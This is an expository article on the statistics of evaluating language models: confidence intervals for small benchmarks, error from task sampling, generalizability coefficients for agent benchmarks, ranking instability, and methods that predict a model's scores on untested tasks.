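log(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ + bᵢ, with bᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

Here p is the chance that model j gets item i right. The equation is the logistic curve of item response theory, written in log-odds. The term aⱼ is the model's level on an item of average difficulty, and bᵢ is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. Statisticians call bᵢ a random effect because they treat the tested items as a sample from one distribution of difficulty and estimate how wide it is. Untested items come from the same distribution, so the fitted equation also gives a prediction for them.

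To get generalized accuracy from the equation, the researcher calculates the model's probability of success across the whole range of item difficulties and averages the results. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on an item of average difficulty, and τ is 2. Its average over all items is only about 70%, because hard items lower its chances by more than easy items can raise them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes calculating this average by simulation.

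Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages did. According to NIST's summary, the simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated trials narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Part of the mixed model's gain in precision presumably comes from the other 21 language models, whose results help to show how hard each item is.

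Chemistry questions had especially high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The models may struggle with different things from people, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an evaluator could not rely on the labels to choose harder or easier questions for models.

Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Success varied more from question to question on the penguin problems, where the models were fairly consistent on any one question, than on the fallacies, where they were less consistent.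 If a model scored 83% on equally many questions of each kind, with one attempt at each, the usual formula would give both scores the same error bar. Repeated attempts at the same questions would then reduce the error more for the fallacies, whereas improving the penguin estimate would mostly require new questions.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The item effects must roughly follow the assumed distribution, and a normal curve may fit badly if a benchmark mixes many trivial questions with a few that are nearly impossible. The simple equation also assumes that an item has the same difficulty for every model. Items that one model saw in training are easier for that model alone, and the equation has no term for this. The effects must also be independent, which they are not when questions share a passage.

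Researchers can add terms to relax some of these assumptions. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six Gemini models using a random effect for each of 428 items and another for each of the nine subtests that contain them. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes an effect for every combination of model and language, which allows for a model being unexpectedly weak in, say, Swahili. But it still assumes that all these effects are independent draws from normal distributions. NIST points out that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and that a failed check can reveal a problem in the benchmark. An evaluator who hasn't run these checks is probably better off using the wider interval from a simple average.

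### When there are few questions

The rule of "two standard errors either side" relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. But many current benchmarks have few scores to average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a mathematics competition with 15 problems, a set of 75 machine-learning contests, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

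The rule fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never get a question wrong. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true value by simulating 80,000 sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, from success rates they had chosen. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also did badly. It cannot help when all 20 answers are correct, because every resample is also perfect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which 95% bootstrap intervals from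 15 right-or-wrong items contained the true value only 69% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate that would not make the observed score surprising. The usual interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, but Wilson's method calculates it afresh for each candidate rate. With p as the observed share correct and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

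[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 correct answers out of 20, this method gives an interval of 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 it gives 76% to 99%. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. After S successes in n questions, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval contains its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, this is also about 84% to almost 100%. Either calculation takes a line or two of code.

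In the simulations with 15 items, the Wilson interval contained the true value 96% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds the normal interval unreliable and the common alternatives reasonable, although Wilson's coverage fell to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The choice hardly matters for large samples. With 140 correct out of 200, the Wilson interval is 63–76% and the normal interval is 64–76%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal formula is safe, because it depends on the data. There is little reason to look for one, since using the Wilson interval takes no extra effort.

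When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small samples of grouped questions, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage. The comparison favoured this model, because they generated the data from the distributions it assumed. When they varied the distributions, though, the model generally did no worse than the normal formula.

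*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting larger models of this sort, including to evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The software uses results from related groups to estimate each one, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. This improves estimates from small samples if the groups are in fact related. The user has to choose prior distributions and check that the calculation has converged, which takes much more work than calculating a Wilson interval.

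### A sample from which population?

All of these intervals for generalized accuracy treat the items as a random sample, but hardly any benchmark is one. Miller calls the population of questions "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, states that its intervals assume its 225 short scenarios represent a broader domain. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on the programming site LeetCode and later dropped one. The nearest population they can define is the free problems released in that period, and they took all of those, so they did not sample randomly from anything wider. They call the idea of a larger population an idealisation.

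The interval also leaves out errors that every item shares. For example, if an AI model grades the answers, a strict grader lowers the whole score, and adding items does not correct the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines one safety benchmark and attributes 43.8% of the variance in its scores to the choice of grader. An evaluator who used one grader and calculated the error from the spread of item scores would miss this variance.

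These omitted errors can be much larger than the interval. ImageNet's test set contained tens of thousands of pictures, so the sampling error in a model's accuracy was well under one percentage point, but accuracy fell by far more than that on the rebuilt test set.

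## How many tasks, and how varied, support a claim about a whole class?

A claim about a whole class of tasks generalises from a sample of those tasks, but error bars for new questions do not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Psychologists once made the same omission with words. In a typical experiment, people read a list of nouns and a list of verbs, and the researchers drew a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that the usual statistics accounted for chance in which people were chosen but treated the words as if there were no others, even though another list might have given a different result. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

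### Twenty tasks of fifty items

Suppose a model averages 70% over 20 tasks with 50 items each, and its true success rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across tasks. The square of this standard deviation is the between-task variance.

An evaluator who pools all 1,000 items gets a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 points. That is roughly right for new items of the same 20 tasks. For the whole class, the standard error is

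√[(B + W/m)/n]

where B is the between-task variance, W is the average variance of a single item's result within a task, m is the number of items per task and n is the number of tasks. Here B is 0.0225 and W is 0.1875, so the standard error is about 3.6 points. (This is the clustered standard error with tasks as the groups.) The 1,000 items are worth about 160 independent ones.

The evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing B in advance. The 20 observed task scores would have a standard deviation of about 16.2 points, a little more than 15 because each score also includes some chance variation from the items. Dividing 16.2 by √20 gives a standard error of 3.6 points.

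A 95% interval for the class average extends about 8 points either side of 70%. The range for a single new task is far wider, because a new task can differ from the average as much as the old ones did. If the true rates are roughly normally distributed, that range runs from about 38% to 100%. Testing more tasks narrows the interval for the average, but even an evaluator who knew the average exactly could say only that the rate on a new task would probably be above 40%.

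The standard error for the class average depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of items:

| Tasks | Items per task | Total items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

With 50 items per task, it takes about 42 tasks to estimate a class's average score to within 5 points and about 117 to estimate it to within 3. A class whose scores vary more from task to task needs more tasks.

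### Guarantees that hold for any spread

Twenty tasks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem by assuming the worst. If an evaluator draws n tasks independently from the class, and draws the items within them at random, then with 95% probability the average score is within

√(ln 40/(2n))

of the class average. This comes to about 30 points for 20 tasks and 10 points for 200. The margin is wide because it has to cover a model that gets everything right on some tasks and everything wrong on the others.

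The inequality also assumes that the evaluator settled on the model, prompt and scaffold before seeing any results. Someone who tries 100 scaffolds and reports the best needs a margin that holds for all 100 at once, which raises the margin to about 46 points for 20 tasks and 14 for 200.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) extends this kind of reasoning to systems that learn from many tasks and then have to learn new ones. A task is a probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs, and an environment is a probability distribution over tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, each task is to tell one character from all the others. The learner uses m examples of each of n tasks to choose a set of candidate solutions, which it then searches whenever it is given a new task. For handwriting, it might choose a set of solutions that ignore small rotations.

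Baxter proves that, with enough tasks and enough examples of each, the sets of hypotheses that do best on those tasks will do about as well, on average, on new tasks from the same environment. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of a measure of how many different sets the learner could have chosen. More examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks, because the learner has to learn about the environment as well as each task.

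A model with a low average error can still do badly on some tasks, and Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how many. If a model's average error over the class is 2%, at most one task in ten can have an error of 20% or more. If the average error is 30%, as in the 20-task example, up to half the tasks can have an error of 60% or more.

The theorem doesn't help choose the size of a benchmark. For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, its formula gives about 130,000 tasks even when the learner has only one set to choose. It also describes performance after learning from examples of the new task, so it applies better to a model that people fine-tune for each task than to one they test as it is.

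*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and should measure generality, which it defines as expected performance over an environment of tasks. It supports this with a theorem that the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), where nm is the total number of items. If that were true, 20 tasks with 5,000 items each would be as informative as 100,000 tasks with one item each.

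Their proof contradicts this. An intermediate step contains two error terms, one that shrinks as 1/√m and another that shrinks as 1/√n. Only more tasks can reduce the second, yet they drop it from the final formula without explanation. In the 20-task example, going from 50 to 5,000 items per task lowers the standard error only from 3.6 points to 3.4, whereas the formula predicts a drop to a tenth of its original value.

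The theorem is right about how much 20 tasks improve on one. With independent tasks, the error falls by a factor of √20, here from 16.2 points to 3.6. Dhar and colleagues leave the between-task error out of the single-task bound too, so both bounds are too small but their ratio is correct. More tasks therefore give a better estimate of generality, but they don't guarantee that the model is general or that the tasks represent the class. Dhar and colleagues take it as given that the tasks are representative when they assume independent draws from the environment.

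They also argue that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. This seems right, though it doesn't fit well with defining generality as an average.

### Which differences count as error?

Clark's criticism was about words, but a score also depends on the prompt, the scaffold, the grader and chance. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, accounts for all of these together. The analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as models, and which conditions the result should hold across. Each kind of condition is called a facet. A first study estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from each combination of facets. The analyst can then calculate how reliable the scores would be with more tasks, prompts or other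 conditions.

The usual measure is the generalizability coefficient:

V(signal)/[V(signal) + V(error)]

V(signal) is the variance due to the difference of interest, and V(error) is the variance from everything else that could change the result.

The sources of error depend on the claim. If several models attempt the same tasks, a task that suits one model better than another affects their ranking. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and task. A task that is equally hard for all the models doesn't affect their ranking but does affect their scores, so the same data usually support a claim about ranking better than a claim that a model scores, say, 70%.

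Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how the choice of facets matters when language models are the graders. Three models mark 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. The five runs agree closely for any one model and wording, with an agreement statistic between 0.91 and 0.94. But the coefficient for a single mark is only 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Running the same combination five times raises it to 0.78, while four marks from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

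Narrowing the claim also raises the coefficient. With one mark from every combination of model and wording, it is 0.93 for a claim about language-model graders in general and 0.98 for a claim about the marks these three models would give, because disagreement among the three then no longer counts as error. Kishore also built in a bias towards long answers, worth 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. The coefficient did not reveal this bias, because all the graders shared it and the calculation therefore counted it as signal.

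### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Most of its results come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover web browsing, customer service, programming and scientific work. The data contain 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models using 13 scaffolds. (A model at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.) The other 13 benchmarks, from a collection called the Harbor Index, have only three to eight tasks each, and the paper used them to check one of the results.

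A task here is a single problem, so the benchmarks correspond to the 20 tasks in the earlier example. Hardy and colleagues fitted a mixed model in log-odds, with a random effect for each facet and for most combinations. They estimated these standard deviations:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Role when ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | Cancels out |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | Cancels out |
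| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | Cancels out |
| Task × model | 0.88 | Error |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | Cancels out |
| Model | 0.78 | Signal |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.69 | Cancels out |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.55 | Error |
| Benchmark × model | 0.52 | Error |
| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | Error |

The effects marked "cancels out" cancel only if every model attempts the same tasks through the same scaffolds. Even then, they change each model's score, and the largest effects are much larger than the differences between models. A model with a 50% chance of solving a typical task has only about an 8% chance of solving one that is a standard deviation harder. An agent's raw score therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

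For ranking models within one benchmark, the coefficient is

M/[M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s)]

M is the variance between models, MT the interaction between model and task, MS the interaction between model and scaffold, and R the remaining variation. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. As t grows, the terms divided by t approach zero and the coefficient approaches M/(M + MS/s). Adding similar tasks cannot raise it above that limit.

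Hardy and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each of the nine benchmarks, both for the underlying models and for fixed systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
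| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

All nine benchmarks rank fixed systems reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. A company choosing among these systems already has enough tasks, provided its own work resembles those tasks. The coefficients for ranking the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most 0.10. The lowest is for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, and the highest is for CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45.

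The figures are low because changing the scaffold can change which model looks best. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree about the models if both were used on the same tasks, and got 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough, since each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

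For a claim about agent tasks in general, the benchmarks are a sample too, and a model that happens to suit one benchmark adds error. Hardy and colleagues project that a fixed budget of tasks gives a coefficient of about 0.44 when spent on one benchmark and 0.75 when spread over all nine. The variances in their first table (the standard deviations squared) show why. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, one benchmark gives

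0.608/(0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46

After its first term, the denominator contains the interactions of model with benchmark, model with scaffold, and model with both. Using nine benchmarks divides the model-benchmark and three-way terms by nine, which gives a ratio of 0.76. Most of the remaining error is the interaction between model and scaffold, and using three scaffolds instead of one would raise the ratio to about 0.88. The smaller Harbor Index data showed the same benefit from breadth.

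Spreading the tasks also saves money. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking.

They also compared their estimated model effects with model rankings on four outside benchmarks. The estimated effects agreed with those rankings better than plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences in correlation was clearly distinguishable from zero.

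All these coefficients depend on which models are compared. If the models are close in ability, M is small and the coefficient is low, however good the benchmark. The quality of the added benchmarks also matters. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best, reduced the reliability of the whole collection more than removing any other benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so separating scaffold effects from benchmark effects relies heavily on the other two.

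### Learning about one task from the others

Evaluators often want an estimate for each task as well as for the class, and may have few items for each. Treating every task separately gives noisy estimates, while assuming that all tasks have the same success rate ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. In a simple version, the estimate for a task is

w × (its own score) + (1 − w) × (the average over tasks), with w = B/(B + W/m)

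In the 20-task example, w is 0.86, so a task with a score of 40% gets an estimate of about 44%. With five items per task instead of 50, w falls to 0.375 and the estimate rises to 59%, because chance accounts for most of the variation among five-item scores. For an untested task, m is zero and the estimate is the average, with the full 15-point spread around it.

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate their HiBayES software with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024 that got 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right and 47% of 1,257 coding questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both, which is a much better description of what we can conclude from two domains.

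They add that hierarchical estimates let evaluators generalise more confidently to new contexts, including real-world deployment. This follows only if the new context is exchangeable with the tested ones. With so few domains, the result also depends heavily on the prior. In their example, the prior implies that domains differ with a standard deviation of around 0.1 in log-odds, yet coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. That prior would probably make the predicted range for a third domain too narrow.

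Partial pooling can also mislead about an unusual task, because it pulls the estimate towards those of dissimilar tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, 2026) uses other tasks in a way that avoids this problem. It builds on a method that combines many less reliable labels with a few reliable ones. Suppose an AI grader passes 75% of 1,000 answers. Human experts recheck 50 of them and pass 70%, whereas the grader passed 80% of the same 50. The corrected estimate is 75% minus 10 percentage points, or 65%.

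A correction based on 50 answers is imprecise. Emmenegger therefore first recalibrates the grader with expert labels from other tasks, then corrects the result with the task's own labels. If the other tasks are misleading, the final correction still removes the bias, but the interval is wider. In a large study with human annotators, the method substantially narrowed the intervals when labels were scarce. The ICML version, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation*, proves that the gain depends on a nonlinear relation between the grader's labels and the truth. A linear recalibration adds nothing to the standard method.

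The two methods fail in different ways, so the choice between them depends on how confident the evaluator is that the tasks are alike. Emmenegger's method needs some good labels for every task, so it cannot support conclusions about a task that has none.

### Varied tasks and unstable rankings

A model's average score can hide its strength on particular tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a model that did poorly overall on a computer vision suite but dominated certain types of task. When different models do best on different tasks, the overall ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the results.

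In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, and others combine the rankings from each task. Zhang and Hardt apply Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections to the benchmarks that combine rankings. The theorem shows that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into an overall ranking while meeting three conditions: the rule follows unanimous preferences, no single voter has complete control, and the order of any two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.

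An example shows the last condition failing. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. The evaluator then adds a weak model C, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. If A had beaten B on all five tasks, adding C could not have put B ahead.

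Average scores have a similar weakness, because the ranking can depend on the scale used to mark each task. Suppose model A scores 80 and 50 on two tasks and model B scores 70 and 58, so A leads by 65 to 64. If the evaluator halves all scores on the first task, B leads by 46.5 to 45.

Zhang and Hardt measured diversity as how much the model rankings differed between tasks, and sensitivity as the effect of changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to a given benchmark, because the benchmark's tasks do not produce every possible set of rankings. If the rankings have enough structure in common, a stable overall ranking may exist. Researchers therefore have to test a particular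 suite to find out how unstable it is.

This is consistent with Hardy and colleagues' advice to spread tasks over many benchmarks, because the two results vary different things. Zhang and Hardt compare suites whose tasks disagree more or less, while Hardy and colleagues hold the disagreement fixed and increase the number of benchmarks. In the formula, more disagreement increases the interaction between model and benchmark, and adding benchmarks increases the number it is divided by. So a varied class needs more tasks than a uniform one. A narrow suite can have a very stable ranking because all its tasks measure much the same thing, but the ranking supports a claim only about what those tasks measure.

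### Near-duplicate tasks

The formula for the 20-task example assumes that each task is an independent draw from the class, but real suites often contain variants of one task. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, for example, come in three sizes each. Counting each size as a separate task raises the total from 23 to 27 without making the benchmark noticeably broader, and it gives each of those two tasks three times the weight of any other in the average.

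The correction for grouped questions also works for tasks, with families of similar tasks as the groups. Suppose the 20 tasks form five families of four close variants, and the true success rates within a family have a correlation of 0.9. The 20 tasks are then equivalent to 20/(1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 5.4, independent tasks, and the standard error for the class average rises from 3.6 points to 6.6.

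The evaluator can allow for this by averaging within each family and treating the five families as the sample. Five averages give such an uncertain estimate of spread that the 95% interval has to extend about 2.8 standard errors either side, instead of two. The 1,000 items that seemed to give the class average to within 8 points now give it to within about 18. To narrow the interval, the evaluator would need to add a sixth family, because more variants of the same five tasks would hardly help.

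## Can results on some tasks predict results on others?

In the earlier example, a model that averaged 70% over 20 tasks could score anywhere from about 38% to 100% on the next one. The range is that wide because it is based only on the model's own results. Evaluators often also have other models' scores on the next task, and if most of those are low, this model's score will probably be low too. Researchers have used this idea to develop methods that predict a model's scores on dozens of tasks from a small number of its answers.

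### Why scores rise together

A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at reading too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the results of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and found a positive correlation between every pair of tasks, averaging 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between questions about a table of penguins and questions about coloured objects, both of which involve looking up facts in a list. It was only 0.11 between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying.

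Results on some tasks correlate because the tasks require the same skill. But a larger reason is probably that models differ in size, training data and age, and whatever makes a newer or larger model better tends to improve its results on nearly every task. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Researchers first used this regularity in scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which replace size with benchmark scores. According to Kearns, the method condenses a model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages on which the models differ most. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the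 score on another task from those numbers.

### From difficulty to prediction

Item response theory makes the same kind of prediction from individual items. Besides the model's ability and each item's difficulty, the two-parameter version uses each item's discrimination:

p = σ(α(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, α is its discrimination and σ is the logistic function. An item with a high α sharply separates models with ability just above δ from those just below it. If α is near zero, strong and weak models do almost equally well on the item.

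To use the formula, a researcher first estimates α and δ for every item from models that have already answered it. A new model then answers a few items, and the researcher finds the θ that best fits its answers. Putting that θ into the formula gives the model's chance of success on each of the other items.

Suppose a new model gets 7 of 10 items right, and each item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The ability that best fits this result is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On another task, whose items have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, the predicted score is σ(0.85 − 2), or 24%. If those items had a discrimination of 2, the prediction would be 9%.

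Ten answers give only a rough estimate of ability. Fisher information measures how much each answer tells us about θ. It equals α²p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for each item here. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information from the ten answers, or 1/√2.1 = 0.69. The 95% interval around the predicted 24% therefore runs from about 8% to 55%.

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. An item the model has a 95% chance of getting right gives only about a fifth as much information. Adaptive tests use this by re-estimating the model's ability after each answer and choosing the next item to match that estimate.

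The multidimensional version allows for several abilities:

p = σ(α(θ₁k₁ + θ₂k₂ + … − δ))

Each weight k is how much the item draws on one of the abilities. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading, and model B has the reverse. On an algebra item with weights of 1 and 0, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, A has a 73% chance of answering correctly and B has a 27% chance. If the weights are instead 0.5 and 0.5, both have a 50% chance. A single ability estimated from such mixed items would be the same for A and B, so it would give the same prediction for both on the algebra item.

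The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That assumption is questionable for some items, because skill at algebra won't help a model that misreads the question.

### Sixteen items, 112 tasks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) judged sets of test items by their predictive validity, which is how well results on them predict performance on other tasks. The data contain the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, reading and finance.

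In each of 20 trials, they picked 55 language models at random and used their answers to fit a multidimensional statistical model, with one general ability that counts towards every item and a few narrower abilities. Each of the other 10 language models answered items from 16 tasks. The method chose these items one at a time, based on the language model's answers so far, and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 items, and by less than 6 after 128.

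With only 16 items, predictions based on a single ability were about as accurate as those based on several. Choosing the items carefully greatly reduced the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) needed to bring the error below 7 points. Random selection took almost 400,000 tokens, the adaptive method took 141,000, and a version that also accounted for each item's token use took 22,000. For a fixed number of items, predictions improved when the items came from more tasks, which fits the earlier finding that adding tasks helps more than adding items per task.

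Results varied by task, with some of the largest errors on competition mathematics, a reading test called SQuAD and BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the tasks were short and had clear right answers. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, but a small trial with one of them, Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy.

The 112 tasks were new to the tested model, but the result depends on the 55 other models having already answered every item in them. The researchers used those answers to set each item's difficulty, discrimination and weights. Krumdick and colleagues therefore showed that a few answers from a new model can predict its scores on tasks that other models have already answered, but they did not test prediction on tasks without such answers. Some of the held-out tasks must also have been closely related to the ones used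 for prediction, because the 163 tasks come from only 27 benchmarks and the researchers split them at random.

### Tasks that no model has attempted

If no model has attempted a task, a forecaster has no results from which to estimate α and δ and has to judge the difficulty from the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating what an item demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same rubrics, and its dimensions include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on every dimension. These ratings do not depend on any group of models, whereas an item's difficulty in item response theory is relative to the models that attempted it.

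Suppose a model usually succeeds on items rated 3 or lower for quantitative reasoning and usually fails on items rated higher. If all the items in a new task are rated 5, we can predict that the model will usually fail on them, even if no model has tried them.

The general-scales researchers trained a statistical model on the ratings and past successes and failures, then used it to predict results on new tasks and benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for a language model they fine-tuned to make the same predictions. It was only slightly better than that language model at predicting which items a tested model would get right. Accurate probabilities matter more for forecasting a task's overall score, because the score is an average over items. But the error across all the new tasks together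 can be small even when the errors on single tasks are large, if some forecasts are too high and others too low.

These forecasts depend on the rubrics capturing what makes an item hard for a model. Keller and colleagues found that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were a poor guide to difficulty for models, which is a reason for caution. Rated demands are much more detailed than those labels, and the results on new benchmarks suggest that they are a better guide. Still, a forecast for a task that no model has attempted deserves much less confidence than Krumdick and colleagues' figure of 7 points.

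Ratings can also help when a benchmark exists but few models have been tested on it. *Scales++* uses the ratings to choose a small subset of items, and the evaluator runs the new model only on those. With 0.5% of the items, the method's estimates of the full score are off by 2.9 points on average. It needs no results from earlier models, which makes choosing the subset about 18 times cheaper than with methods that do.

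### Filling in a table of scores

Answers to individual items are often hard to obtain, while benchmark scores are published all the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the cells in their table have a score, because nobody runs every model on everything. To predict the rest, they convert the known percentages to log-odds, put all the benchmarks on a common scale and fit

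predicted score = overall average + model level + benchmark level + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. For example, if u₁ measured how much a model specialises in coding, v₁ would be positive for coding benchmarks, and the product u₁v₁ would raise a coding-specialised model's predicted scores on them.

When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. The predicted scores put 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a typical benchmark, and 92% of the pairs that were at least five points apart. Much greater accuracy may not be possible with such data. The table mixes scores that developers and outsiders obtained with different prompts and settings, and changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points.

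Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of new models. For each of 27 models, they fitted the method to older models only, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median error over all 30 is the 25th percentile of the errors in the 20 real predictions.

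They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as their own method's. When the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, the error fell to 3.5, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had seen some of the published scores in training.

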